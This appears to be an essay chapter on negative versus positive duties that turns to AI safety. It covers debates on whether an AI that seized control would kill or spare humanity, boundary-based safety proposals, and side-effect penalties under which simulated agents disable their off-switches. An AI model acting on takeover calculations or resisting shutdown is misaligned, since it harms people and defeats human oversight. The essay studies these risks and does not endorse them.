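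The American philosopher Peter Railton made pollution the centre of his objection to natural property rights in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985). Smoke drifts across property lines and into people's lungs without their consent. If rights forbid every such crossing, even a campfire could be a violation, and a theory that many people associate with free enterprise would require most factories to close. If rights allow crossings that do little damage or bring large benefits, we need a standard other than property lines to decide which crossings are allowed.

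The threshold can't be a single fixed probability either. If people could ignore any chance of harm below one in a million, they could press a button for a small benefit when it had a slightly lower chance of killing one person. They could also press it when it had the same chance of killing a million people, which MacAskill and Mogensen think is clearly absurd. The threshold must therefore get stricter as the possible harm grows. Anyone setting it must also decide whether it applies to single acts or whole lives. If the motorist makes 25,000 trips, her 1% lifetime risk comes to about one in 2.5 million per trip, so a threshold that seems strict for a lifetime might be lenient for each trip.

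Unruh bases a threshold for permissible risk on Woollard's account of belonging. A ban on every slight risk would leave people with almost no say over their own bodies and possessions, so they may impose small risks when giving up the activity would be a serious burden. They may use an oven, for example, but may not drop stones from a balcony for fun. The account gives plausible verdicts and explains why some risks are permissible and others aren't. But the driver must then compare the danger to others with the burden on herself, which is the kind of judgement that was supposed to make duties of aid unclear.

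### The paralysis argument

So far the harms have been ones that people could foresee, at least roughly. MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the ordinary view gets into much worse trouble over harms that nobody can foresee. Their argument can be set out in eight steps:

1. Almost anything a person does is likely to change who will exist. A woman who drives to the supermarket slightly delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg.
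2. The people who exist because of her trip will affect others, who will affect others in turn. Over time the trip causes a great many deaths and prevents a great many others.
3. She has no more reason to expect harms than benefits from these distant effects, and no more reason to expect harms if she drives than if she stays at home.
4. If she drives, she does whatever harm results. If she sits still at home, she merely allows whatever harm follows.
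5. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm, and stronger than reasons to provide an equal benefit.
6. Reasons to provide a benefit oneself are no stronger than reasons to let it come about.
7. The unforeseeable effects are so large that ordinary benefits such as groceries can't outweigh the difference.
8. So she should do as little as possible.

Step 6 prevents the good she does from cancelling out the harm. Suppose she has the only vial of a drug and can either use it to save one person or let someone else use it to save five. She should clearly let the five be saved, so saving people herself cannot matter much more than letting someone else save them.

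Suppose the trip will cause 1,000 deaths and prevent 1,000, and that if she stays at home, 1,000 people will also die and 1,000 will survive. Each death she causes counts as −2, each death she allows as −1, and each life saved, by her or by anyone else, as +1. Driving then scores −1,000 and staying at home scores zero, a difference that a carton of milk does not justify.

MacAskill and Mogensen think it is absurd to conclude that people should sit still, and that anyone who holds the ordinary view must therefore give something up. They offer a simpler case to show that the reasoning is not a trick. Someone can get a dollar by shaking a box of enchanted dice, which will then either save a life or kill someone, with neither more likely as far as she knows. Most people who believe in a constraint against harm would say that she must not shake the box, and MacAskill and Mogensen think driving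 to the supermarket is much the same.

Several replies try to show that the driver does not do the distant harms. The forum post *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that practical reasoning uses a narrower idea of causation, on which a woman's marriage may count as a cause of her child's birth but her schoolteacher does not. A related reply is that other people's free choices break the connection between the driver and the harms. MacAskill and Mogensen answer it with the case of an arms trader, who should not sell weapons to a murderous dictator even though the dictator will choose how to use them and could buy them elsewhere. This shows that acting through other people doesn't always excuse someone. But the arms trader knows what his customer will do, whereas the driver knows nothing about the descendants of a couple she delayed at a junction.

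Unruh nevertheless thinks ignorance of the details cannot excuse the driver. Someone who knows that pouring an unknown chemical into a well will eventually poison people has a reason not to do it, even if she can't say whom it will harm or when.

Step 4 is also open to doubt because doing nothing is not always innocent, as Bennett's case of the person sitting on a patient's chest showed. MacAskill and Mogensen accept this and are not completely sure that their argument supports staying still. If it doesn't, they think it requires something nearly as bad, such as a life without plans or intentions.

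They favour escaping paralysis by acting for the sake of the very long-term future, for instance by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits might then be large enough to justify the unforeseeable harms. But this permits only acts that serve that purpose, so "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". A person who escaped this way could no longer complain that consequentialism is too demanding.

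### Whether anyone's risk goes up

Unruh tries to avoid requiring either paralysis or a life of service to posterity. She argues that the constraint against harm does not forbid everyday acts that leave everyone's prior risk of harm unchanged. A person's prior risk is their risk at the time the agent decides.

She illustrates this with a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge. If Ann puts it there, she endangers drivers who were safe. If the rock is already there and Ann swaps it for an identical one, the new rock will probably fall at a different moment and hit a different driver, but the swap doesn't put any driver in more danger than before. Unruh thinks a trip to the supermarket is like the swap, because for any future person, the trip is as likely to prevent an early death as to cause one.

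MacAskill and Mogensen had already objected to a similar reply. In their example, a town considers buying an ambulance that will automatically run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of patients on board. The ambulance would make every resident safer overall, yet buying it seems wrong. Unruh answers that the constraint applies to each kind of harm separately. The ambulance lowers everyone's risk of dying for lack of treatment but raises their risk of being run over, and the lower risk of one harm does not offset the higher risk of the other. The supermarket trip, by contrast, does not raise the risk of any kind of harm.

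This answer depends on how one divides harms into kinds. The trip does raise people's risk of being killed by a driver who would not otherwise have existed. Unruh could say that nobody has reason to care about that driver's ancestry. But Carlsmith's Wilfred, who minds only that he dies, also would not care whether an ambulance or an untreated illness killed him. Unruh needs a reason to treat deaths caused by ambulances as a separate kind of harm that is not also a reason to classify deaths by the driver's ancestry.

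It also matters whether the reason against harming disappears or only weakens when nobody's risk goes up. Unruh sometimes says only that it weakens, which is not enough. If the difference between causing and allowing a death shrank to a hundredth of a life, a trip for milk that caused 1,000 deaths would still have the equivalent of ten lives against it, and the milk would not outweigh them.

Her best support for the stronger claim is a case about vaccines. An officer can distribute doses from either of two stores, and the same proportion of doses in each will cause the disease. Using the second store would save a little paperwork but would make different people ill. Using it seems permissible however many people get ill, so the fact that the officer's choice determines who the victims are seems not to matter morally by itself.

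If that is right, the driver can ignore the unforeseeable deaths but not her exhaust. On Bressler's central estimate, carbon dioxide raises the risk of early death across the world, and most of the people at risk gain nothing from her trip. Unruh's reply therefore doesn't solve Lichtenberg's problem.

### Restraint and reach

The more people an act affects, the harder it is to avoid harming anyone. Suppose an act gives each of N people an independent chance p of dying. The chance that it kills at least one of them is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the expected number of deaths is Np. The figures below assume that p is one in a million.

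| People affected | Chance of killing at least one | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 10 million | More than 99.99% | 10 |

Each person faces the same risk in every row, so a rule based only on individual risk would treat the rows alike. It would let someone kill ten people for a benefit that justified only a tiny chance of killing one. A rule based on total deaths would avoid this, but it would restrict agents more as their actions affected more people. Someone who lights a stove in a village could ignore a risk that a power company would have to spend millions to remove.

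Restraint can be easy even for an agent whose actions affect many people, because powerful agents often have better alternatives. A company that can generate electricity from sunlight at the same price loses nothing by giving up coal, however many people the coal was killing. Governments can also make restraint easier for everyone else. Lichtenberg notes that when San Francisco banned plastic bags in large supermarkets and chain pharmacies in 2007, shoppers no longer had to research the harm or remember to refuse a bag. But an agent that affects millions of people whatever it does, and has no harmless way to get what it wants, can keep a strict duty of restraint only by giving up most of its aims.

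## What restraint and help would cost a superintelligent AI

An AI far more capable than all of humanity would affect everyone on Earth whatever it did, so restraint could mean giving up a great deal. It might also have so many resources that the loss would hardly matter to it. AI researchers have argued about what would happen if such an AI took control of the world and cared only slightly about people, and whether leaving them alone would be the least demanding way for it to act on that concern.

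### What an AI would gain by killing everyone

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that an AI with no concern for people would kill them. He said it could burn plants and animals for energy and surround the Sun with solar collectors, which would freeze the Earth. Killing people would also remove the risk of their building a rival AI. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that Soares should put numbers on his argument, and guessed that killing humanity would add between a trillionth and a billionth to such an AI's resources.

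He thought the main drawback of sparing people, for the AI, would be delay. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would probably wreck the climate and kill people as a by-product. He guessed that keeping the Earth livable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

Delay reduces how much of the universe can be reached, because the universe is expanding. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that a signal leaving Earth now could eventually reach places that are 16.5 billion light-years away today, and explains that this range keeps shrinking. Each year of delay shortens it by about one light-year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so a year's delay loses about 3 ÷ 16.5 billion, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, of the reachable universe. A month's delay loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one part in 66 billion.

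Counting stars gives nearly the same answer. Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach* reports that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year, and Ord estimates that at least 10²¹ are still within reach. Denkenberger (2025), in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, also expects a delay of about a month but estimates the loss at roughly one part in a trillion. That looks about fifteen times too low but is still within Christiano's range.

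People give up larger shares than this for many reasons. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment, or even on respecting gods hardly anyone believes in. A billionth of the $60,000 a year earned by the woman in the earlier example is less than a hundredth of a cent.

Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50%, and thought the most likely reason was conflict between AIs. Expanding a few days sooner gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but it can give one of them a much larger share. If two rivals each double their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, it ends up with half as much industry as the other. A weaker AI might also kill people to seize power, because it could not otherwise be sure of winning.

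Other exceptions depend on what the AI wants. It might dislike people, want the Earth in particular for a giant data centre, or strongly prefer to get things soon. An AI that valued next year's resources 5% less than this year's would lose about 0.4% by waiting a month, nearly 300 million times the loss from receding galaxies. Ryan Greenblatt partly answers the point about impatience in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), arguing that an AI that impatient would have less reason to attempt a takeover, since much of the gain would come late, and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans instead.

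### A low price is not a motive

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), argues that the size of the solar system is no reason to expect superintelligent AIs to leave the Earth alone. The Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output. The same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77.18, and Arnault will not send a stranger that amount just because he can afford it. If he spent it on an expensive cookie, the explanation would be mainly that he wanted the cookie, not that he was rich.

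Yudkowsky argues that people could not count on paying for the sunlight by working for the AI. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything, but this doesn't guarantee that a worker can earn enough to live on. When cars replaced horses, it was not always profitable to keep feeding the horses. To pay for its sunlight, humanity would have to produce more of what the AI wanted than the AI could produce with the same light.

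Suppose sparing people would take a share c of an AI's resources, and the AI is willing to give up a share k for their sake. It spares them if k is greater than c. Yudkowsky points out that if k is zero, the AI won't spare them however small c is. This is correct, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who argued that k is quite likely to be more than a trillionth.

Christiano argues mainly from the example of humans. He estimates that humanity would give more than a millionth of its resources to protect what weaker creatures want, although nobody designed people to do so. He expects an AI's preferences to be a similar jumble, and the more separate preferences it has, the more likely it is that one of them is kind. Training puts little pressure on an AI to lose a concern that uses almost none of its resources. Developers also train AI systems to imitate people and to behave kindly.

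As Christiano understands Yudkowsky's view, human kindness came from a series of accidents that AI systems will not repeat, such as a need to trade favours and a habit of using empathy to predict other people. Christiano replied that having many separate routes to kindness makes it seem less like an accident. He was more impressed by the argument that evolution shaped people's feelings before they could reason their way past them, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more intelligent. He thought this would eliminate kindness only if kindness was a disadvantage in training.

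Humans are a single example, and a poor guide to minds that developers produce in a very different way. But a trillionth is a very low bar, so anyone confident that AIs will fall below it needs a strong argument. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) suggests that learning from human writing might give AIs about as much concern for humanity as people would have for a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. The essay accepts that even a rescue that would take a trivial share of an AI's resources depends on the AI having that concern.

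Competition could wear away such a small concern. Raemon (2024), in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?*, collected the earlier exchanges and invited new answers. Eli Tyre answered that if AIs build further AIs and compete for resources, those best at seizing resources will multiply, and faint concern for humans will gradually disappear. Greenblatt replied that an AI can care about people for their own sake and still do whatever it must to keep its power. He agreed that in an all-out race, an AI with a millionth of its resources to spare might be unable to save anyone.

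A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a more basic objection, that an AI that cares slightly about people won't necessarily spend even a small share of its wealth on them. A shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than filling 1% of her basket with apples. At 160 billion stars a year, a month's delay would lose an AI about 13 billion stars, so an AI that valued humanity's survival as much as a million stars would not wait.

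Greenblatt answered that he meant an AI that would give up a billionth of its resources, however much it could do with them. He conceded that an AI that cared only about how matter ends up arranged would not. But many people do not think that way, and he doubted that even a fairly utilitarian person would kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy. A person who refuses treats killing more like one of Nozick's side-constraints than like a harm to be weighed against other harms and benefits.

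This makes the size of the universe less reassuring. A larger universe helps if the AI is willing to give up more for people as its wealth grows, as Greenblatt supposes. If the AI instead values people at some fixed number of stars, a larger universe makes restraint a greater sacrifice, because each month of waiting loses more stars.

Estimates of the outcome differ widely. Greenblatt thinks that if AIs take over, there is an 85% chance that they will have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 70% chance that they will have one strong enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Part of the motive might be external. For example, an AI might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for having spared humanity. Allowing for other causes of death, he expects about half of all people to die if AIs take over.

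In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), Levin responded with a figure of about 89%. He thinks many misaligned AIs would not calculate their losses in galaxies. For example, a discovery in physics might disrupt an AI's understanding of the world so much that it attacked humanity despite great harm to itself. Both figures are guesses, and they differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how sensibly a dangerous AI would pursue its aims.

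### Sunlight and life support

Yudkowsky's essay also gives numbers for comparing restraint with help. Suppose an AI wants all the energy the Sun gives out. It could leave a gap in its ring of collectors so that the Earth kept its sunlight, or it could take that sunlight and use a little of the energy to keep everyone alive.

The Sun gives out about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ reach the Earth. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so, as Yudkowsky notes, 800 billion watts (8 × 10¹¹) would run all eight billion people. To leave the Earth its sunlight, the AI would have to forgo more than 200,000 times as much energy as it would need to run every human body.

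| What the AI provides or leaves alone | Power (watts) | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of Arnault's $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A hundred times what human bodies use | 8 × 10¹³ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 4 cents |
| What human bodies use | 8 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

The last row underestimates the energy that life support would take. It covers only what bodies burn, but crops usually store 1% or less of the light that falls on them, and people also need air, water, warmth and somewhere to live. The AI would have to build all of this and move everybody in. It might also want to guard people so that they couldn't build a rival. The middle row allows a hundred times as much energy for all this, and the sunlight the AI would give up is still about 2,000 times greater.

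Most people, like the commuter, give up little through restraint because they have little use for what they leave alone. The AI in this example wants everything, so restraint would mean giving up all that people have, while help would mean giving up only what they need. It would give up more through restraint, because people have far more sunlight than their bodies need. In the same way, a conqueror who wanted a farmer's land could feed the farmer for much less than the land was worth.

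The farmer would still have a complaint, and so would humanity. If the AI blocked the sunlight, it would deprive people of something they had always had, and then support them on a tiny part of it. On Woollard's account, someone who removes the oxygen from a room kills the person inside, and taking away the Sun's light looks like the same kind of act. Life support might prevent the deaths, and the AI would give up less by providing it than by leaving the sunlight alone. But the AI would still have taken people's world from them, so it would not have fulfilled its duty not to harm them.

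Leaving the Earth its sunlight would also require the AI to act. The collectors would give off heat as infrared radiation, and Denkenberger points out that the AI would have to direct it away from the Earth to stop the planet from overheating. Once the AI had built the collectors, it would be in much the same position as the poisoner who has to warn her victim.

The calculation also depends on the AI wanting every watt. Yudkowsky expects at least some AIs to want that much, partly because companies will keep building more ambitious systems as long as those earn more money. He adds that even a lazy AI might build an ambitious one to do its work. If he is wrong and the AIs are satisfied with a few billion watts each, they could leave the Earth its sunlight and lose nothing.

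Christiano's figures are shares of everything the AI could ever acquire, not of one star's output. If the AI could reach 10²¹ stars, the Earth's sunlight would be less than 10⁻³⁰ of the total, and both that sunlight and life support would be negligible. The important factor would be how long each option delayed the AI's expansion.

On that measure too, Greenblatt thinks that the AI would give up more by preserving the Earth than by keeping people alive in shelters. The AI could expand at full speed until it could build the shelters, pause while it moved people in, and then carry on. In discussion of his notes, he guessed that the pause would probably last less than a month, and that sparing the Earth would probably delay the AI by less than a year. If the delays were actually a month and a year, the AI would give up about twelve times as much for restraint as for shelters, rather than 200,000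 times as much. The larger ratio applies to an AI that has only the Sun to draw on, or cares mostly about the near future.

### Whether an AI that cared would leave people as they are

Soares accepted that an AI might give people a good future if it were willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on what they want, in precisely the right way. He doubted that an AI's slight concern for people would take that form. He thought that humans who met a young alien civilisation would be more inclined to teach the aliens the meaning of friendship than to give them what they wanted. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the money could instead help them develop into creatures capable of friendship.

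An agent may therefore care about the weak and have ample resources to help them, yet still not leave them as they are, because with the same resources it can turn them into something it likes better. Soares thought an AI's preferences about humans would probably lead it to do something like this to them, or to replace them.

Christiano replied that ordinary kindness includes paying attention to how the other party responds. If people tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it, they would try something else. He argued that, in practice, respecting someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and that an AI would not need a perfect theory of human preferences to recognize that humans do not want it to kill them.

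Soares worried less about help that people would reject than about help they would accept. They might agree to every change and become something that would have horrified them at the start. He compared this to letting teenagers commit themselves permanently to whatever philosophy they held at the time. Christiano's argument made him somewhat more inclined to think that an AI might keep people alive and distort them, and he allowed that the chance of this was at least one in a thousand.

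Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, doubted that concern for existing creatures would survive much reflection. A very capable AI might decide that the people alive in 2022 deserved no more consideration than the other minds it could create, some of which it would like better. He compared this to people giving up sacrifices to gods they no longer believed in. Greenblatt found it implausible that most humans, after reflection, would let existing people die against their will to make room for something better. Habryka's argument is stronger for AIs than for humans, since nobody knows which of an AI's values would last.

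Yudkowsky and Soares developed the objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They note that even people who want to preserve nature might remove its parasites. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change some things about it too. They also list ways in which an AI could devote a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want" and still ruin people's lives. It could grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or hold people forever to the moral views of the 2020s.

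Most of these are cases of help going wrong. An AI that left people on Earth with their sunlight and did nothing else to them would not grant disastrous wishes or edit anyone. Christiano's answer is therefore most convincing if the AI's slight concern takes the form of restraint, though its developers might find it hard to specify what counts as leaving people alone. People would still face their own wars and diseases, and they could still build another AI, which would give the first one a reason to supervise them.

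But restraint also takes more resources. The least demanding way to preserve people might be to scan their brains and run them as computer programs, known as uploads. Greenblatt estimates that this could take around a trillionth of the AI's resources, while preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth. Many people would regard being scanned and destroyed as death, whatever happened to the copy. Christiano accepted that this distinction mattered if an AI would devote only a trillionth of its resources to kindness, but thought that at a billionth people would not have to die at all. An AI willing to devote an amount between those two might copy everyone rather than leave them where they were.

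## Whether non-interference is easier to specify for an AI than good treatment

Before an AI can leave people alone, its developers have to specify what leaving them alone involves. Isaac Asimov's short story "Little Lost Robot" (1947) describes a simple attempt that goes wrong. The First Law of Robotics forbids robots to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm, so it combines a negative duty with a positive one. People at a research base in space work for short periods in radiation that is too weak to hurt them but can destroy a robot's brain. The robots keep rushing in to rescue them, which interrupts the work and ruins robots. The base therefore obtains some robots whose First Law forbids only injuring human beings.

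An irritated researcher tells one of these robots to get lost, and it hides among 62 ordinary robots that look just like it. Susan Calvin, the manufacturer's robot psychologist, has to find it. LitCharts' *Little Lost Robot* recounts her warning that a modified robot could release a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight before it hit him. Once the weight was falling, the robot would no longer be the active agent and could let it strike him.

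Letting go of the weight seems harmless because the robot can still catch it. Failing to catch it is only an inaction, so the man dies without the robot breaking its law. The poisoner who says nothing at teatime is in a similar position, except that her first act was plainly wrong.

Asimov's engineers could have closed this gap by requiring robots to stop any harm they had set in motion. They could also have had robots judge each act by what would happen if they did nothing afterwards, in which case letting go would count as killing. Either rule would work here, but "do not injure" doesn't include either rule. Restoring the missing clause would also protect the man, but the robots would again drag people away from risks those people had chosen to take.

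### A list of prohibitions that would be enough

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher usually known as davidad, thinks a longer list of prohibitions might succeed where Asimov's single rule fails. In December 2022 he proposed the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis" ("deontic" means concerning duties). It supposes that engineers have a mathematical model of the world that can predict the results of an AI's plans over a limited period. The hypothesis is that there is a set of measurements with three properties:

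1. People can understand what each one measures. It stands at zero if nothing bad of a certain kind happens and falls below zero if something does.
2. If all of them stay near zero, humanity is very likely to be safe from extinction and similar catastrophes.
3. Technology within the reach of science can very probably keep them all at zero together.

Such a list would be far shorter than a description of everything people value. Dalrymple hoped the list would be enough to get humanity through the period in which a new AI could destroy it, and that harder questions about the good life could be left for later.

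His third condition is joint satisfiability, which the null action can't guarantee here. The measurements cover everything that happens in the world, including what people and other AIs do. If a terrorist releases a virus while the AI does nothing, the measurement for pandemics falls. The list is therefore negative only in the sense that each item is something bad. An AI that has to keep every measurement at zero has to protect people as well as leave them alone.

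To define what should be measured, Dalrymple turned to work by Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who had tried to describe the boundaries of living things mathematically. The main tool is the Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of something from its surroundings. If I stands for the inside, E for the environment and B for the blanket, then P(I, E | B) = P(I | B) × P(E | B). This means that anyone who knows the state of the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by examining the environment. A cell's membrane is roughly a Markov blanket, since the surrounding fluid affects the cell only through what the membrane lets in.

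A person's blanket would include her senses, through which the world affects her, and her movements and speech, through which she affects the world. Somebody who talks to her uses these channels, but a bullet bypasses them, so predicting what happens inside her body requires knowing about the bullet as well as what she sees and hears. An AI could in principle detect this difference from patterns of cause and effect, without the upbringing that teaches people about bodies and consent. Dalrymple hoped this would work even for an AI whose concepts were very unlike human ones.

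The rule would also limit what the AI could do for people. Dalrymple accepted that it probably couldn't be used to stop people dying of cancer, because a tumour grows inside a person's boundary and the AI would have to cross that boundary to treat it. He thought it could still prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

One could add an exception for treatment the patient asks for, but the AI would then have to recognise valid consent. The formula has no term for permission, so it can't distinguish a surgeon's cut through the skin from an attacker's. It has the opposite problem with fraud, which it could miss because a lie reaches its victim through her ears just as the truth does. Asimov's robots might have done better with boundaries than with the full First Law, because they would have had no reason to pull willing workers out of weak radiation. But radiation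 passes through the skin, so it would probably count as a crossing, and the robots would then have needed to know whether the workers were willing.

Some boundaries also lie inside others. In an essay on how people should treat AIs whose values differ from theirs, Carlsmith notes that liberal societies let people do mostly what they like in their own homes but do not let them abuse their children there. Outsiders may break into the house when someone inside is violating the child's boundary. People also dispute how much of a child's life the parents should control. The mathematics might identify the child, the family and the country as separate units, but it would not show whose boundary should take priority.

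Dalrymple's early description of how an AI might use boundaries treated violations as harms to be weighed against each other, rather than treating boundaries as side-constraints. In August 2022 he imagined a "night watchman", an AI powerful enough to stop anyone from going to war, which would guarantee everyone basic security and do nothing else. It would try to make the worst-off citizen's score as high as possible, where violations of a citizen's boundary lower her score. Suppose Ann's score is −5 and Ben's is 0. If the watchman could raise Ann's score to −3 only by harming Ben in a way that lowered his to −3, it should do so, because the lowest score would rise from −5 to −3. This aim is very close to what Nozick called a utilitarianism of rights.

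By August 2023 Dalrymple was describing a different arrangement, in which people would confine a very capable AI and take from it only plans for limited tasks. They would carry out a plan only after a mathematical check showed that it met safety criteria, including respect for human boundaries. Here the boundaries do act as side-constraints, because a plan that crosses one fails the check however much good it would do.

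Since then the idea has advanced more as engineering than as a general theory of safety. In 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by Dalrymple, to develop mathematical guarantees for AI systems in particular jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. Prohibitions are comparatively easy to write for a grid. British rules, for example, normally require its frequency to stay between 49.5 and 50.5 hertz. Success with a grid would show that engineers can check an AI's plans against a list of prohibitions, but not that anyone can write a list sufficient to keep humanity safe.

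### Turning "no side effects" into a formula

A few years earlier, machine learning researchers had tried to formalise a more modest agent, one that does its job without needlessly disturbing anything else. They worked on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. If designers reward a robot only for crossing a room quickly, it will knock over any vase in its way. The designers can add a penalty for breaking vases, but they can't list everything else the robot should leave intact.

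Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty. At each step, the agent receives its reward minus β × d, where d measures how far the world has moved from a baseline and β sets how much that matters. Their measure, relative reachability, is based on which states of the world the agent could still bring about:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

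Here S is the set of all possible states, b is the baseline state and c is the current one. R(b; s) is how easily the agent could get from b to state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula averages the losses over all states and ignores gains.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either whole or broken, so there are eight possible states. The robot can break vases but can't mend them. While all three are whole, it can reach all eight states. If it breaks one, it can reach only four, so d, the share of states it can no longer reach, is 4/8. If it breaks all three, only one state is left and d is 7/8. A simpler measure, based only on whether the robot can get back to the baseline, would give the maximum penalty of 1 in both cases, so a robot that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other two.

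Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalised this idea as attainable utility preservation. Their agent has its real task and a set of other goals that it never pursues. Before acting, it estimates how well it could achieve each of these goals if it took the action and if it did nothing. The penalty is the sum of the differences:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

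Qᵢ(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The penalty is then divided by a scaling factor and multiplied by λ, which sets how cautious the agent is.

The extra goals don't have to relate to what people want. Turner and his co-authors generated them at random, and in one test five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner where nobody could retrieve it. Their explanation is that a drastic change affects the chances of achieving almost any goal, including those the designers forgot to specify.

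Both formulas compare the world with a baseline state, which designers have to choose. As in the dispute over the Colorado creek, this choice largely determines what counts as interference. The following example combines two small simulated worlds that Krakovna and her colleagues used to illustrate the options. A conveyor belt in a restaurant carries a dish of sushi and a vase. At the end of the belt, a diner will eat the sushi and the vase will fall and break. A robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt and loses 10 points for each object whose final condition differs from the baseline. People want the robot to save the vase and leave the sushi for the diner.

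With a starting-state baseline, the designers compare the result with how things were when the robot was switched on, with the sushi uneaten and the vase whole. With an inaction baseline, they compare it with what would have happened if the robot had never done anything. With a stepwise baseline, they compare the predicted results of each move with those of doing nothing at that moment.

| What the robot does | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
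|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| Saves the vase | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Saves the vase and removes the sushi | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt | 30 | 50 | 30 |

With the starting-state baseline, the robot scores highest by taking the diner's lunch away, because the diner would change the world by eating it. With the inaction baseline, it scores highest by collecting its points for saving the vase and then putting the vase back to be smashed, since the vase would have broken without the robot. The behaviour people want scores highest only with the stepwise baseline.

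Krakovna and colleagues found these errors in experiments that scored agents from 0 for the undesirable behaviour to 1 for the best possible. Agents with no penalty scored 0.8 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world. Adding a relative reachability penalty with the starting-state baseline cut the sushi score to 0. The most common version of the penalty, which also discourages changes that the agent could reverse slowly, cut the vase score to 0 when combined with the inaction baseline. A badly specified rule of non-interference can therefore make an agent interfere more than it would with no rule.

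The stepwise baseline can miss delayed effects. If the designers compare only the moment after each move, putting a vase on the belt incurs no penalty, because the vase is still whole. By the time it breaks, the robot is being compared with a world in which the vase was already on the belt. Turner and colleagues give a similar example in which an agent's only extra goal is to stay switched on. Each step it stays on is worth one point, and each later point is worth 0.996 of the one before. Disabling its off-switch now gives the agent 1 ÷ (1 − 0.996) = 250 points. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, which gives it 249. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1, even though the agent's operators would shut it down if it did nothing at both steps.

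Asimov's robot reasons in the same way. It treats letting go of the weight as harmless because it could still catch it, just as the agent treats doing nothing as harmless to its survival because it could still disable the switch. Both research groups solve the problem by working out what would follow if the agent did nothing from then on, so letting go of the weight incurs the full penalty. But if somebody else drops a weight, the robot has no reason to catch it. Turner's penalty may even discourage it from catching the weight, because saving a life changes which goals people and robots can achieve.

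Turner's group penalises increases in the agent's abilities as well as decreases because an agent that avoids shutdown can do more than one that accepts it. A penalty on losses alone would therefore let the agent hide from its operators. In Krakovna's experiments with the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled an off-switch, whereas agents penalised for all changes did not. But the broader penalty also makes it harder for an agent to make changes that people would welcome.

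An agent will still cause damage if it gains more by doing so than it loses from these penalties. Krakovna and colleagues deliberately chose penalties over a strict ban on irreversible change, because a ban would forbid making an omelette. But if an agent loses 10 points for each object it breaks and earns 1,000 for completing its task, it would break 99 objects if the task required it. A very capable AI pursuing enormous gains might harm people for the same reason, unless its designers had set the penalty high enough in advance.

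The original methods also worked only in tiny worlds. Relative reachability has to compare every pair of states, so a world with a million states has a trillion pairs. In 2020 Turner and colleagues adapted his method to larger simulations based on the Game of Life, a mathematical model in which simple patterns grow and collide, using one random extra goal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the extra goals with scores from overseers such as smaller AI models, and adjust the level of caution as mistakes occur. Their agent still needs a safe baseline action to fall back on.

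### Machines that cannot simply stop

Doing nothing may not be safe for an agent that is already moving. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing would cause a crash. With a stepwise baseline, the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, or for any other damage the crash would have caused anyway. They suggest using "following the road" as the baseline, but admit that it is hard to define an equivalent for every task.

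The earlier argument that all negative duties can be kept at once relied on doing nothing being harmless. This fails for a self-driving car once it is moving, because the car keeps going when its computer does nothing and could hit someone. Engineers therefore program a fallback, which is usually to pull over and stop.

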